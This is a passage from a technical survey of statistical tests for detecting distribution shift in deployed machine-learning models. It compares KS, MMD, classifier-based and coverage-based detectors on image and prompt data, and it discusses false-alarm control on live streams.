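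The p-value usually comes from a permutation test. Shuffling which inputs belong to the window does not change the similarities between inputs, so the operator computes the similarities once and averages them differently after each shuffle. *Credal Two-Sample Tests of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) notes that such a test has exactly the intended significance level.

The number of similarities is still a problem with large samples. Two samples of 1,000 inputs give a table of 4 million entries, and two samples of 10,000 give 400 million. *A Permutation-free Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2022) describes a version of the test without the shuffling. This version is hundreds of times faster but loses a factor of about √2 in power.

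### Training a classifier to separate the two samples

A domain classifier, described earlier as a way to list typical shifted inputs, can also serve as a test. If the distributions are the same, its accuracy in telling new reference inputs from new window inputs should be near 50%. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, set out the procedure for two samples of equal size:

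1. Label the reference inputs 0 and the window inputs 1, and pool them.
2. Shuffle the pool and divide it into a training part and a test part.
3. Train a classifier on the training part.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test part.
5. Compute how likely an accuracy at least this high would be if every prediction were a coin toss.

The separate test part is necessary because a flexible classifier can memorise its training inputs and separate them perfectly even when there is no shift. Without shift, the number of correct predictions on the test part follows a binomial distribution with a success rate of 50%. With 200 test inputs, the classifier must reach an accuracy of about 56% to raise an alarm at the 5% level.

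If the classifier's true accuracy exceeds 50% by ε and the test part has *n* inputs, the power at significance level α is approximately

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt n-z_\alpha/2}{\sqrt{1/4-\varepsilon^2}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and $z_\alpha$ is 1.645 for a level of 5%. With a true accuracy of 60%, the power is 89% with 200 test inputs and 41% with 50. A larger test part increases *n* but leaves fewer inputs for training, which tends to lower ε. Lopez-Paz and Oquab recommend thinking of this as a trade-off, in which simple classifiers need less training data but miss more complicated differences.

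The classifier's accuracy also gives a lower bound on the total variation distance (TV) between *P* and *Q*, because no classifier can exceed an accuracy of (1 + TV)/2 on samples of equal size. A true accuracy of 60% therefore shows that the distance is at least 0.2.

*Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) lists two weaknesses of the accuracy-based test: it cannot use the whole sample to compute its statistic, and accuracy is a discrete number, which reduces power. Accuracy also discards evidence by counting a prediction of 51% the same as one of 99%. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (Cai, Goggin and Jiang, 2019) uses the predicted probabilities instead, so its test approximates the likelihood ratio test described earlier. The statistician Jerome Friedman's original proposal, described in *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (2023), also applied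 an ordinary two-sample test to the classifier's scores.

Lopez-Paz and Oquab's own test performed well when the differences were clear. They applied it to conference papers from different fields, such as Bayesian methods and neuroscience, using a network with only 20 hidden units. The test had 100% power for all five pairs of fields, compared with 88% to 100% for the standard MMD test.

### The experiments of Rabanser and colleagues

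*Failing Loudly*, by Rabanser and colleagues, compared all these tests on the same shifts in MNIST and CIFAR-10, with ResNet-18, a standard image network, as the classifier. The windows held between 10 and 10,000 images, but no more than 1,000 for MMD because it requires so much computation.

The shifts included adversarial changes, random noise, combinations of rotation, translation and zoom, and the removal of images of one class, which is a pure label shift. Some shifts combined several of these changes. The noise and the geometric changes came in three strengths, and most shifts affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the images concerned. Each setting was repeated with five random splits of the data into reference and test images.

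The table gives the percentage of shifted windows that each method detected at the 5% level, averaged over all the shifts. The "untrained encoder" is a network with random weights that reduces each image to 32 numbers.

| Representation and test | *k* = 10 | *k* = 50 | *k* = 100 | *k* = 1,000 | *k* = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax probabilities, KS tests | 19 | 47 | 47 | 70 | 79 |
| Untrained encoder, KS tests | 12 | 27 | 33 | 56 | 77 |
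| Raw pixels, KS tests | 3 | 26 | 36 | 54 | 72 |
| Untrained encoder, MMD | 20 | 40 | 43 | 61 | not run |
| Softmax probabilities, MMD | 16 | 25 | 35 | 50 | not run |
| Raw pixels, MMD | 14 | 22 | 28 | 55 | not run |
| Predicted classes, chi-squared | 3 | 12 | 22 | 46 | 57 |
| Domain classifier, binomial test | 1 | 11 | 21 | 51 | 67 |

KS tests on the softmax probabilities performed best overall. This surprised Rabanser and colleagues, because the theory behind BBSD covers only label shift and the Bonferroni correction is strict. The method is convenient for operators because they can use a classifier they already have.

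The same probabilities gave worse results with MMD, even though MMD can detect joint changes that separate KS tests miss. This is probably because a well-trained classifier gives most classes a probability near 0. The KS test depends only on the order of the values, so it can detect a typical probability rising from 0.0001 to 0.001, a change that hardly affects the distances MMD uses.

Reducing the probabilities to predicted classes halved the detection rate at *k* = 100. The domain classifier did badly with small windows, unlike in Lopez-Paz and Oquab's experiments. It was a ResNet-18, which has millions of weights, and with a window of 100 it had only 50 window images to train on. A smaller or pre-trained classifier might have done better.

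The averages hide large differences between shifts. With KS tests on the softmax probabilities and a window of 100, the detection rate was 82% for large shifts, 38% for medium ones and 14% for small ones. Even with windows of 10,000, the tests detected the weakest noise only 10% of the time. When a window contained only images of class 0, often with half or more of them also rotated or moved, 20 images were enough to detect the shift every time. An overall rate of 47% therefore depends as much on the choice of shifts as on the method. The rate for any one kind of shift also comes from only about 30 runs.

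The theory covers pure label shift, but the detection rate for it was only 7% with windows of 100, 40% with 1,000 and 70% with 10,000. The shifts were small. Removing 10%, 50% or all of the images in one of ten equal classes changes that class's share by about 1, 5 or 10 percentage points. With 10,000 reference images, the KS test needs a gap of about 17 points for windows of 100, 6 points for 1,000 and 2.5 points for 10,000. It should therefore detect roughly none, one and two of the three degrees of removal, respectively, which is close to the observed rates. The guarantee for BBSD covers only whether the predictions differ, so a window of practical size may still miss the difference.

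Rabanser and colleagues do not present the method as a defence against an adversary who designs a shift to leave the representations unchanged. Their adversarial images do not test that case, because they designed the images only to make the classifier wrong. The KS tests detected the shift in 43% of windows of 100 images.

### Representations from inside the network

The softmax probabilities summarise the information relevant to the network's own task and may not reflect other changes in the image. *MAGDiff* (Arnal, Hensel and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses a layer inside the network. For each input, it multiplies every weight in the layer by the activation that feeds into it, which gives a table of how strongly the input activates each connection. It averages these tables over the training images in each class, then measures the distance from a new input's table to each average. A ten-class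 network gives ten distances per input, to which *MAGDiff* applies the same KS tests and Bonferroni correction.

They compared the distances with softmax probabilities on noise, blur and geometric changes, mostly in standard image collections, and repeated each test 1,500 times. Averaged over these settings, the power was:

| Representation | *k* = 10 | *k* = 100 | *k* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
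| Distances to class averages | 7.4% | 40.7% | 80.4% |
| Softmax probabilities | 4.0% | 24.7% | 59.2% |

The largest gains came from blur. With half of the MNIST images strongly blurred and windows of 100, the distances gave 92% power, compared with 5% for the softmax probabilities. On Fashion-MNIST, distances from the last layer did slightly worse than the probabilities on average (44.9% against 46.2%), while distances from two layers earlier did better (53.7%). The distances did not improve detection of label shift. Arnal and colleagues had expected this because the softmax output already summarises the network's information about classes.

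Part of the gain may come from how the tests behave rather than from the extra information. For the weakest shifts on MNIST, the softmax tests raised an alarm in almost 0% of windows, although a 5% false alarm rate was allowed. Ties and dependence between the probabilities probably made the tests too strict. A permutation test on the smallest p-value would bring the false alarm rate up to the full 5% and might reduce the gain.

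Adding numbers to the representation does not necessarily help. Arnal and colleagues got unimpressive results when they combined the distances with the softmax probabilities, and they attribute this to the stricter Bonferroni correction.

### Embeddings and language-model prompts

A language model has no fixed list of classes to test, so researchers compare embeddings instead. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a neural network computes to represent the meaning of a text. Texts with similar meanings should have embeddings that are close together.

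*Don't Change My View* (2025) describes one such test, which it credits to Levin and colleagues. An auditor can use it to check whether someone has changed a language model's hidden instructions. The auditor sends the same set of prompts to the model under two sets of instructions, collects several responses to each prompt and computes their embeddings. The test statistic is the cosine similarity between the two groups' average embeddings, which measures how closely they point in the same direction. For the permutation test, the auditor shuffles responses between the two groups separately for each prompt, so differences between prompts do not affect the result. Like the t-test on single scores, this test compares only averages, so it can miss a change that makes the responses more varied but leaves their average the same.

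*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) also tests embeddings of responses and reports an effect size as well as a p-value. The effect size is useful with large samples, where even a trivial change can be statistically significant.

Both methods look for changes in a model's responses, whereas *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) measures changes in the inputs. It compares samples of 1,000 prompts from different periods, groups of users and places, taken from WildChat, a collection of a million real conversations with OpenAI models. Its main measure, MAUVE, clusters the prompts' embeddings and compares how often each cluster occurs in the two samples, much as a chi-squared test compares how often each predicted class occurs. MAUVE is close to 1 for similar samples and close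 to 0 for very different ones.

Pairs of samples drawn at random from the whole collection had an average MAUVE of 0.96. The average was 0.61 between groups of users, 0.54 between earlier and later prompts, and 0.05 between places. Perplexity, which is high when a language model gives a text a low probability, differed much less from its random baseline. Seegmiller and Preum suggest that the models were trained on so much text that they gave few prompts a low probability. A score from the model itself can therefore miss a change that is obvious in the embeddings.

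They did not run a formal test, but their 72 random pairs could be used for one. If a pair of samples had a lower MAUVE than all 72, its p-value would be 1/73, or 1.4%. This calculation assumes that prompts are independent. Seegmiller and Preum found that heavy users often sent near-identical prompts from a template, so one of them could dominate a window. An operator who wants to know whether the user population has changed should therefore keep each user's prompts together when shuffling between the samples.

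## Coverage-based detection and the experiments that compare the approaches

With 1,000 classes, the Bonferroni correction makes separate KS tests on the softmax probabilities very strict. In their usual form, these tests also reprocess the whole reference sample for every window. Bar-Shalom and colleagues return to one uncertainty score per input in their method, coverage-based detection. It replaces the average score with counts of how many inputs in the window are confident enough to pass each of ten thresholds, and raises an alarm if too few pass.

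### Finding the thresholds and bounds

Coverage-based detection comes from selective prediction, in which a model abstains when its confidence is below a threshold θ. Coverage is the share of inputs whose confidence is at least θ. Bar-Shalom and colleagues measure confidence as 1 minus the predictive entropy. The method uses only the order of these values, so any other decreasing function of entropy would give the same results.

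Before deployment, the operator chooses ten target coverages, evenly spaced from 0.1 to just below 1. For each target, an algorithm uses the reference sample to find a threshold and a lower bound on its coverage. A bound is necessary because the coverage measured on a sample is only an estimate. If a share $\hat c$ of the *m* reference inputs passes the threshold, the bound *b* is the smallest number that satisfies

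$$\sum_{j=0}^{m\hat c}\binom{m}{j}b^{j}(1-b)^{m-j}\le 1-\delta.$$

The sum is the probability that at most $m\hat c$ inputs would pass if the true coverage were *b*. When *b* equals the bound, the probability of a count above the observed one is δ. The true coverage is therefore below the bound for less than a fraction δ of reference samples.

To find the threshold, the algorithm sorts the reference inputs by confidence and tries the middle input's confidence as the threshold. If the resulting bound is at or below the target, it tries a lower threshold next. Otherwise it tries a higher one. Each step halves the range, so 49,000 reference inputs take 16 steps. Each step uses δ/16 instead of δ so that all 16 bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. The experiments use δ = 0.01.

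For a target of 0.5, the search ends at a threshold that about 50.7% of the 49,000 reference inputs pass, and the bound is about 50.0%. Once the operator has stored the ten thresholds and ten bounds, the detector no longer needs the reference sample.

### From a shortfall to an alarm

Let $\hat c_j$ be the share of inputs in the window that pass threshold *j*, and $b_j$ the bound for that threshold. The test statistic is the average shortfall:

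$$V=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10}\max\{0,\;b_j-\hat c_j\}.$$

Thresholds at which the window meets its bound add nothing, however far above the bound the window is.

Bar-Shalom and colleagues get a p-value by treating *V* as the average of 10*k* values, one for each combination of input and threshold. If the window violates bound *j*, the value is $b_j-1$ for each input that passes threshold *j* and $b_j$ for each input that fails it. If the bound holds, all the values for that threshold are 0. They then use a one-sided t-test to check whether the mean of the 10*k* values is above zero.

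Suppose 20 of the 50 inputs in a window pass the threshold whose bound is 0.5, and the other nine bounds hold. Then *V* is (0.5 − 0.4)/10 = 0.01, *t* is 1.4 and the p-value is 8%, so the test raises no alarm at the 5% level.

An earlier version of the method, in *Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2022), instead compared the window's average coverage over all thresholds with the average bound, so a surplus at one threshold could cancel a shortfall at another. The fraction of evenly spaced thresholds that an input's confidence clears is roughly its percentile in the reference sample, so the 2022 test was close to a test on the average rank of the inputs' confidence.

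### Shifts that raise confidence

Because *V* counts only shortfalls, the main method cannot detect a shift that makes the model more confident on every input. An appendix to the 2023 paper handles this case with a version that computes an upper bound on the coverage at each threshold and adds up the amounts by which the window's coverage exceeds the bound. A combined test adds the shortfalls and the excesses before running the t-test.

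Bar-Shalom and colleagues left this version out of the main paper because they never observed a shift towards overconfidence in their experiments, which mostly tested noise, geometric distortion and adversarial changes to photographs. But confidence rises under some harmful shifts, as in Lee's supply-chain tasks. An operator who doesn't know which way confidence will move should therefore prefer the combined test, although Bar-Shalom and colleagues report no results for it.

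### The ImageNet comparison

The main experiment used three networks trained on ImageNet: ResNet50; MobileNetV3-S, a small network designed for phones; and ViT-T, a small vision transformer. Bar-Shalom and colleagues split the 50,000 ImageNet validation images at random into 49,000 reference images and 1,000 test images, and repeated this 15 times. They took windows of 10 to 1,000 images from the test images.

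They applied 18 shifts. Sixteen were changes to the test images: five adversarial changes, four levels of random noise, four rotations and three levels of zooming out. The other two replaced the test images, one with ImageNet-O, which contains photographs of objects outside the 1,000 classes, and the other with ImageNet-A, which contains natural photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong.

The competing methods were t-tests on softmax response (SR) and entropy, and KS and maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) tests on either the softmax probabilities or the embeddings. The embeddings here are the activations in the last hidden layer. MMD used at most 1,000 reference images because the computation it needs grows so quickly with the number of images. The table gives the AUROC over windows, in percent, averaged over the shifts.

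| Method | ResNet50, *k* = 50 | ResNet50, *k* = 1,000 | MobileNetV3-S, *k* = 50 | MobileNetV3-S, *k* = 1,000 | ViT-T, *k* = 50 | ViT-T, *k* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SR, t-test | 71 | 88 | 86 | 98 | 76 | 99 |
| Entropy, t-test | 74 | 90 | 85 | 98 | 75 | 97 |
| Softmax, KS tests | 87 | 100 | 89 | 100 | 82 | 98 |
| Embeddings, KS tests | 81 | 86 | 77 | 79 | 82 | 84 |
| Softmax, MMD | 73 | 85 | 86 | 90 | 77 | 93 |
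| Embeddings, MMD | 87 | 83 | 72 | 82 | 82 | 77 |
| Coverage-based | 95 | 100 | 94 | 99 | 94 | 99 |

Coverage-based detection had the highest average for all three networks with windows of 50 images, but its lead over the KS tests on softmax probabilities disappeared with windows of 1,000. The Bonferroni correction applied to the KS tests probably explains part of this pattern, because it weakens detection most on small windows. Coverage-based detection needs no such correction because it uses one number per image.

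A method with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at a low false alarm rate. With ResNet50 and windows of 10, coverage-based detection had the highest AUROC, at 78. But with the threshold set so that 95% of unshifted windows were classified as normal, it detected only 16% of shifted windows, compared with 36% for the t-test on entropy and 44% for the KS tests on embeddings. With windows of 50, coverage-based detection came out ahead, detecting 83%, while the KS tests on softmax probabilities detected 73% and the t-test on entropy 48%. An operator who can tolerate only a few false alarms therefore benefits from the method with windows of 50, but not with windows of 10.

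The individual figures are noisy. Each split leaves only 1,000 test images, enough for one window of 1,000, so the AUROC for one shift at that window size probably comes from 15 unshifted and 15 shifted windows. With so few windows, the measured AUROC of a detector that can't tell the two kinds apart has a standard deviation of about 11 points. This would explain why some results get worse as the window grows, such as the drop from 87 to 83 for MMD on the ResNet50 embeddings. Averaging over 18 shifts reduces the noise but does not remove it, because all the shifts share the same unshifted windows. With ResNet50, the 21-point lead over the entropy t-test at *k* = 50 is large enough to take seriously, but a lead of one or two points is not.

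Bar-Shalom and colleagues also varied the method's settings on ResNet50. A single threshold did relatively badly, while ten thresholds with δ = 0.01, the setting used in the main experiment, did best. With 100 thresholds, the results depended less on δ. Entropy did slightly better than SR. They do not describe using separate shifts to choose the settings, so the main results may slightly overstate the method's performance.

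The 2022 paper includes tests on windows in which only some images had shifted. It used 30 random splits and EfficientNet-B0, another image classifier, and averaged the AUROC over all window sizes up to 1,000. When every image in the window had shifted, the 2022 method had an average AUROC of 99.2, and the KS tests on softmax probabilities had 98.3. When a third of the images had shifted, the averages were 93.5 and 89.2. Neither paper compares the 2022 statistic with the 2023 one, so the benefit of ignoring surpluses is unknown.

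### The same score, averaged or counted

The t-test on entropy and coverage-based detection both start from the entropy of each image, so comparing them is a fair test of how to aggregate that score. On ImageNet-O, with ResNet50 and windows of 50 images, the t-test had an AUROC of 41, which is within the noise around chance, while coverage-based detection had an AUROC of 99. Since both methods used the same entropies, the t-test failed because it averaged them.

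A chart in the 2023 paper suggests a reason. A window of 1,000 ImageNet-O images met the bound at a coverage of 0.9 but fell below it at lower coverages, most of all at about 0.4. The window had too few very confident predictions but no excess of very uncertain ones.

Such a change can leave the average entropy unchanged. Suppose, with invented numbers, that entropy is 0 for 40% of ordinary images, 1 for 50% and 3 for 10%. After a shift, it is 0 for 30%, 1 for 65% and 3 for 5%. The average is 0.8 both times, so a test on the mean misses the shift. But in a window of 200, 60 images pass the strictest threshold instead of 80, a shortfall of almost three standard deviations. More images than usual pass the most lenient threshold (95% instead of 90%), but *V* does not count the surplus.

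The next table shows how much the AUROC over windows of 50 inputs varied between shifts for ResNet50, whose accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images was 80.4%. The adversarial change is one of the weaker ones, and the zoom is the mildest of the three.

| Shift | Fall in accuracy | SR, t-test | Entropy, t-test | Softmax, KS tests | Coverage-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial change | 5.2 points | 43 | 49 | 64 | 88 |
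| Slight zoom | 1.8 points | 44 | 51 | 61 | 81 |
| ImageNet-O | no correct class | 47 | 41 | 98 | 99 |
| ImageNet-A | not given | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

All four methods in the table detected ImageNet-A perfectly, even with windows of 10, so the results on that dataset don't show which method is better. On the slight zoom, coverage-based detection was ahead with windows of 50, but the KS tests did better with larger ones. The KS tests had an AUROC of 91 with windows of 200 and 100 with windows of 500, compared with 76 and 94 for coverage-based detection.

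These experiments leave out a useful comparison, a KS test on the entropy alone. This test would also be sensitive to a change in the mix of confident and uncertain predictions, and it would need no Bonferroni correction because it uses one number per image. Without it, we cannot tell whether the ten bounds are better than an older test on the same score or only better than a t-test.

### How weak are single-input scores?

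Bar-Shalom and colleagues conclude that neither SR nor entropy offers "an effective solution" for detecting shifts in a window. Their ResNet50 results support this for t-tests. On windows of 1,000 inputs, when 95% of unshifted windows passed as normal, the t-test on SR missed 30% of shifts, while coverage-based detection missed about 1%.

That conclusion is too strong for the other two networks. With windows of 1,000, the t-tests on SR and entropy had AUROCs of 97 to 99, compared with 99 for coverage-based detection. On ViT-T, the t-test on SR missed 5% of shifts and coverage-based detection missed 6%. Even with windows of 100, the same t-test had an AUROC of 89 on ViT-T, almost equal to the 90 of the KS tests on all 1,000 softmax probabilities. Coverage-based detection had an AUROC of 95 in the same setting.

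Part of the difference between networks may arise because the shifts harmed some networks more than others. Over the 16 shifts for which the paper gives accuracies, accuracy fell by an average of about 10 points for ResNet50, 14 for MobileNetV3-S and 17 for ViT-T. The strongest noise cut ResNet50's accuracy to 46% and ViT-T's to below 1%. A shift that ruins a network's predictions usually also changes its average confidence, which a t-test can detect. Simple averages therefore seem adequate for large, damaging shifts in large windows, but much less so for mild shifts or small windows.

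The conclusion also covers only two scores. Bar-Shalom and colleagues did not test scores that use gradients or several layers of the network, because calculating them for every image in so large an experiment would have required too much compute.

Dadalto, Alberge and colleagues (2024), in *Combine and Conquer*, tested a wider range. They computed 14 per-input scores for ImageNet classifiers and used a KS test to compare the scores in each window with those of 1,000 reference images. They also combined the 14 scores for each image by converting each score to its percentile among ordinary images and merging the percentiles with Fisher's method, which was used in earlier sections to merge p-values from different inputs.

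The table gives their AUROCs in percent for ResNet-50, first for single images and then for windows of three. The shifted images came from OpenImage-O, which contains photographs from classes outside ImageNet's 1,000. KNN is the distance to the nearest training features, and GradN is a score based on gradients.

| Score | Single images | Windows of three, KS test |
|---|---|---|
| SR | 84.1 | 89.0 |
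| Energy | 88.7 | 93.4 |
| KNN | 87.2 | 89.2 |
| GradN | 84.4 | 67.4 |
| All 14 scores combined | 93.0 | 95.7 |

With windows of eight images, the combined score perfectly separated fully shifted windows from ordinary ones. Per-input scores can thus detect a shift from a handful of images when the shift is severe, as both shifts were here. The network had no correct class to choose for the OpenImage-O images, and ResNet-50's accuracy was 1.3% on the other collection they tested, which contains cartoons, origami and other depictions of ImageNet objects. The mild distortions in the study by Bar-Shalom and colleagues are a harder test.

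The KS test was not a good choice for such small windows. If SR were normally distributed with equal variance in both groups, averaging three scores would give an AUROC of about 96, compared with the KS test's 89. The KS test treats unusually high and unusually low confidence alike, so it doesn't use the fact that new classes tend to lower confidence. For GradN, losing this information made the result worse with three images than with one. But on ImageNet-O, averaging removed the evidence of a shift. No way of aggregating a score is best for every shift, so operators have reason to test their choice on the shifts they expect.

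### Running time

Coverage-based detection is very fast. Bar-Shalom and colleagues measured 0.0005 seconds to test a window of 10 images, whatever the size of the reference sample. With a reference sample of a million, the KS tests on the softmax probabilities took 97 seconds, nearly 200,000 times as long. The million-image timing used synthetic data, since ImageNet has only 50,000 validation images.

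The KS tests are slow because the usual procedure sorts a million reference probabilities for each of 1,000 classes every time a window arrives. Coverage-based detection sorts the reference sample once, during setup, and then only compares each new entropy with ten thresholds.

Much of this gap comes from the way the tests were programmed. An operator could also sort the reference probabilities for the KS tests once and store them. The largest difference between two cumulative distributions always occurs at one of the window's values, so each later test only has to look up where 10 new values fall in each of 1,000 sorted lists. This should take a small fraction of a second. However, the operator would have to store a billion numbers, or about 4 gigabytes at 32-bit precision, whereas coverage-based detection stores 20 numbers.

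Coverage-based detection and the t-tests on SR and entropy all take little computation, and the amount doesn't depend on the size of the reference sample. The argument for counting rather than averaging therefore depends on statistical power.

### Does the bound control false alarms?

The bounds apply to the population. On a poster about the method, Bar-Shalom and colleagues describe the bound as a lower limit on the true coverage. Coverage in any one window also varies by chance, so a bound can fail there even without a shift. They nevertheless write that without a shift they expect all the bounds to hold in the window, making *V* zero.

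When the true coverage is 0.5, the coverage in a window of 50 images has a standard deviation of 0.07. The bound lies less than 0.01 below the true coverage because it is computed from 49,000 reference images. An unshifted window of 50 therefore violates this bound nearly half the time, and an unshifted window of 1,000 about a third of the time. The 2023 paper's chart of the unshifted case shows every bound holding, but it covers only one window of 1,000 images.

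A violated bound alone does not raise an alarm, because the t-test is supposed to allow for chance variation. It would do this reasonably well with one threshold, but with ten it wrongly treats 500 values from 50 images as independent. An image that passes the strictest threshold also passes all the others, so a window that happens to contain few confident images will tend to fall short at several thresholds at once.

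The size of the error can be estimated from the paper's definitions. The figures below are unpublished estimates that use a normal approximation and assume ten targets from 0.10 to 0.91. In an unshifted window of 50 inputs, the coverage averaged over the ten thresholds has a standard deviation of 4.5 percentage points, but the t-test works as if it were only 1.9 points. At a significance level of 5%, an average shortfall of 3.2 points below the bounds is enough for an alarm. The bounds are on average about 0.6 points below the true coverages, so an alarm is certain once the window's average coverage is about 3.8 points too low. This happens in about 20% of unshifted windows.

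The actual false alarm rate would be higher, because *V* ignores the thresholds at which the window's coverage exceeds its bound, so a window can raise an alarm even when its average coverage is normal. For windows of 1,000, the same calculation gives a false alarm rate of at least 10%. A larger reference sample would raise the rate further, because it moves the bounds closer to the true coverages and removes the small margin of safety. The 2022 version has the same flaw, since its t-test also counts each image once for every threshold.

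The published results cannot confirm or refute this. The AUROC depends only on how a detector ranks the windows. A test that raises an alarm for half of all unshifted windows at a nominal 5% level can still have an AUROC of 95 if shifted windows tend to have even smaller p-values. The measure at 95% true positive rate does not help either, because it sets the threshold from the unshifted windows instead of the stated significance level. Bar-Shalom and colleagues included unshifted windows to check for false positives but do not report how often the t-test raised an alarm on them at the 5% level.

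Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2022) claim that their method raises fewer false alarms than the competing methods, based on the area under the precision-recall curve with unshifted windows as the positives. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, this area was 92 for their method and 83 for the KS tests on softmax probabilities. A higher value means that fewer shifted windows are mixed in with the unshifted ones, which is a real advantage. But the curve depends only on the ranking of the windows, so it does not show that the false alarm rate matches the chosen level.

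To fix this, the operator computes the bounds, then draws many windows of the intended size from reference images that weren't used to compute them, and records the t-test's p-value for each window. The operator then sets the alarm threshold at the value that only 5% of these p-values fall below. This is much like the bootstrap in the typicality test of Nalisnick and colleagues. It requires storing only one more number for each window size. It also leaves the ranking of the windows unchanged, so the AUROCs would stay the same in the ImageNet comparison, which supports the ranking but not the guarantee.

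### Satellite and aerial photographs

The ImageNet experiments rely largely on artificial distortions. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* instead uses shifts between independently collected sets of aerial scenes, with drones in mind. It trains classifiers on one collection, RESISC45, and tests them on another, UCMerced. It uses only the classes that both collections share, so the correct label for each test image is always one the classifier has learned. The accuracy of a ResNet-18 fell from 98.2% to 84.4%, and that of a larger vision transformer from 98.8% to 91.5%. The shift was harmful, but the two collections may differ in location, sensor and season at once, and the experiment cannot separate these causes.

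Six single-input scores computed with the ResNet-18 separated the two collections only moderately well, with AUROCs from 0.71 to 0.77 (0.72 for SR). Thresholds that accepted 95% of normal images also accepted 83% to 88% of shifted ones. Most scores took less than a millisecond per image on a graphics processor, and SR took about a quarter of a millisecond. The Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training classes, had the highest AUROC but was also the slowest, at 3.7 milliseconds.

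The window tests compared the features just before the classification layer in non-overlapping windows of 16, 32 and 64 images. The experiment included eight tests from two software libraries, with KS tests from both, and they needed very different numbers of images. The Cramér–von Mises test had consistently high detection rates, even with 16 images. A test based on the Hellinger distance, another measure of the difference between two distributions, had a low detection rate with small windows, but the rate rose with window size.

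The software also affected speed. The KS test ran faster in the Alibi-Detect library than in NannyML. Two methods that used the GPU, including MMD, took less time than the tests that ran on the CPU. These times exclude the model's computation and the wait for the window to fill. A drone that takes one usable photograph a second needs 16 seconds to fill the smallest window, and that wait will usually matter far more than the test's running time.

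The study concludes that window tests generally detect shifts better, while single-input scores respond faster. Supporting the first claim requires the false alarm rate, the share of unshifted windows that raise an alarm, which the main text does not report. The study defines the detection rate as the share of shifted windows that raise an alarm, so a test that always raised an alarm would have a detection rate of 100%. The high detection rate of the Cramér–von Mises test with 16 images could therefore reflect real power, a test that raises alarms too easily, or both.

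The comparison also changes both the method and the number of images. A score with an AUROC of 0.72 on single images can still detect shift well when averaged over a window. If SR were normally distributed with equal variance in the two collections, and the images were independent, the average of 16 scores would have an AUROC of about 0.99 over windows and a power of about 96% at a 5% false alarm rate. Softmax scores are far from normal, so the real figures would probably differ. But the study did not aggregate its single-input scores over the same windows, so we cannot tell from its results whether tests on the features are better than tests on the scores.

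## Testing window after window on a live stream

An operator who runs a model for months tests many windows, and each test is another chance of a false alarm. Suppose a service tests each hour's inputs at the 5% level. If nothing has shifted and the 24 tests in a day are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm that day is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71%.

### Stricter levels for repeated tests

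With a Bonferroni correction, the service would run each of the 24 tests at a level of 0.21%. False alarms would then occur on at most 5% of days, or about 18 days a year. But in the earlier example where a blur raised every X-ray's score by a quarter of a standard deviation, the stricter level reduces the power of the test on the mean of 100 scores from 80% to 36%.

A stream with no end has no number of tests to divide by. Jang, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential Covariate Shift Detection Using Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, give a level for test number *t* that shrinks fast enough:

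$$\alpha_t=\frac{6}{\pi^2}\cdot\frac{\alpha}{t^2}.$$

These levels add up to α however long the stream runs. With α = 5%, the last hourly test of the first month has a level of about 0.000006% and a power of 0.3% against the blur. A permutation test with 999 shuffles could not raise an alarm from the sixth test on, because its p-value cannot fall below 0.001.

Jang and colleagues argue that a monitor cannot be guaranteed to detect a late shift if its chance of ever raising a false alarm has a fixed limit, so they limit only the false alarm rate of each separate test. Their method continuously trains a domain classifier. It tests the classifier on each new input before training on that input, so the operator does not have to set inputs aside for testing.

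In one experiment, a stream of dog photographs switched suddenly from 60 breeds to 60 others. With a target false alarm rate of 1%, the method needed 190 shifted inputs to reach a detection rate of 80%, while a version that held out every second sample for testing needed 720. A kernel test needed only 180, but its false alarm rate was about 2%. When the share of new breeds rose gradually instead, the method needed 620 inputs, by which time that share had reached 80%. The method's false alarm rate stayed below 1% at every step reported, but a 1% rate could still produce about ten false alarms in 1,000 tests.

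### Overlapping windows and dependent inputs

Many monitors use a sliding window, which drops the oldest input when a new one arrives, and test it after every input. Neighbouring windows of 100 share 99 inputs, so their results are nearly the same and false alarms come in runs. The chance of at least one false alarm is still higher than with separate windows. For the test on the mean, two separate windows of 100 have a 10% chance of giving at least one. By a rough calculation, testing all 101 sliding windows within the same 200 inputs raises that chance to about 24%, and over a whole day sliding windows raise it from 71% to about 99%.

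One remedy is to run the monitor on whole unshifted streams, record the largest value of the statistic in each, and pick a threshold that few of these maxima exceed. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) describes this procedure with 50 streams and a threshold at the 97th percentile of the maxima. With so few streams, the threshold depends mostly on the two largest maxima.

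Inputs that depend on each other in time cause false alarms even in a single test. For example, consecutive video frames show nearly the same scene. If the scores of neighbouring frames have a correlation of 0.9, and the correlation falls by 10% with each further frame, a window of 100 frames estimates the mean only about as precisely as 6 independent frames would. A test designed for a 5% false alarm rate then has a rate of about 35%. A permutation test that shuffles single frames has the same problem, because it also treats the frames as independent. The operator can use only one frame in 30, which lowers the rate to about 6% but makes the window take 30 times as long to fill, or can set the threshold using windows of consecutive reference frames.

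Daily cycles need a different remedy. If the reference sample mixes day and night traffic, a window from 2 a.m. has a different distribution, and a powerful test will raise an alarm every night. Comparing night windows only with night reference data avoids this but splits the reference sample. Using a window that spans 24 hours also avoids it but may delay an alarm about a real shift by most of a day.

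### How large the window should be

A larger window has more power, as shown earlier, but takes longer to fill. It also dilutes a shift that begins midway. If the blur starts halfway through a window of 100, the mean rises by only half as much and power falls from 80% to 35%.

To compare window sizes at the same false alarm rate, suppose the operator accepts an average of one false alarm per 2,000 inputs. A test on a window of *k* inputs then has a significance level of *k*/2,000. The table gives the average number of inputs between the start of a shift and the alarm, assuming that windows don't overlap and that the shift begins at the start of a window.

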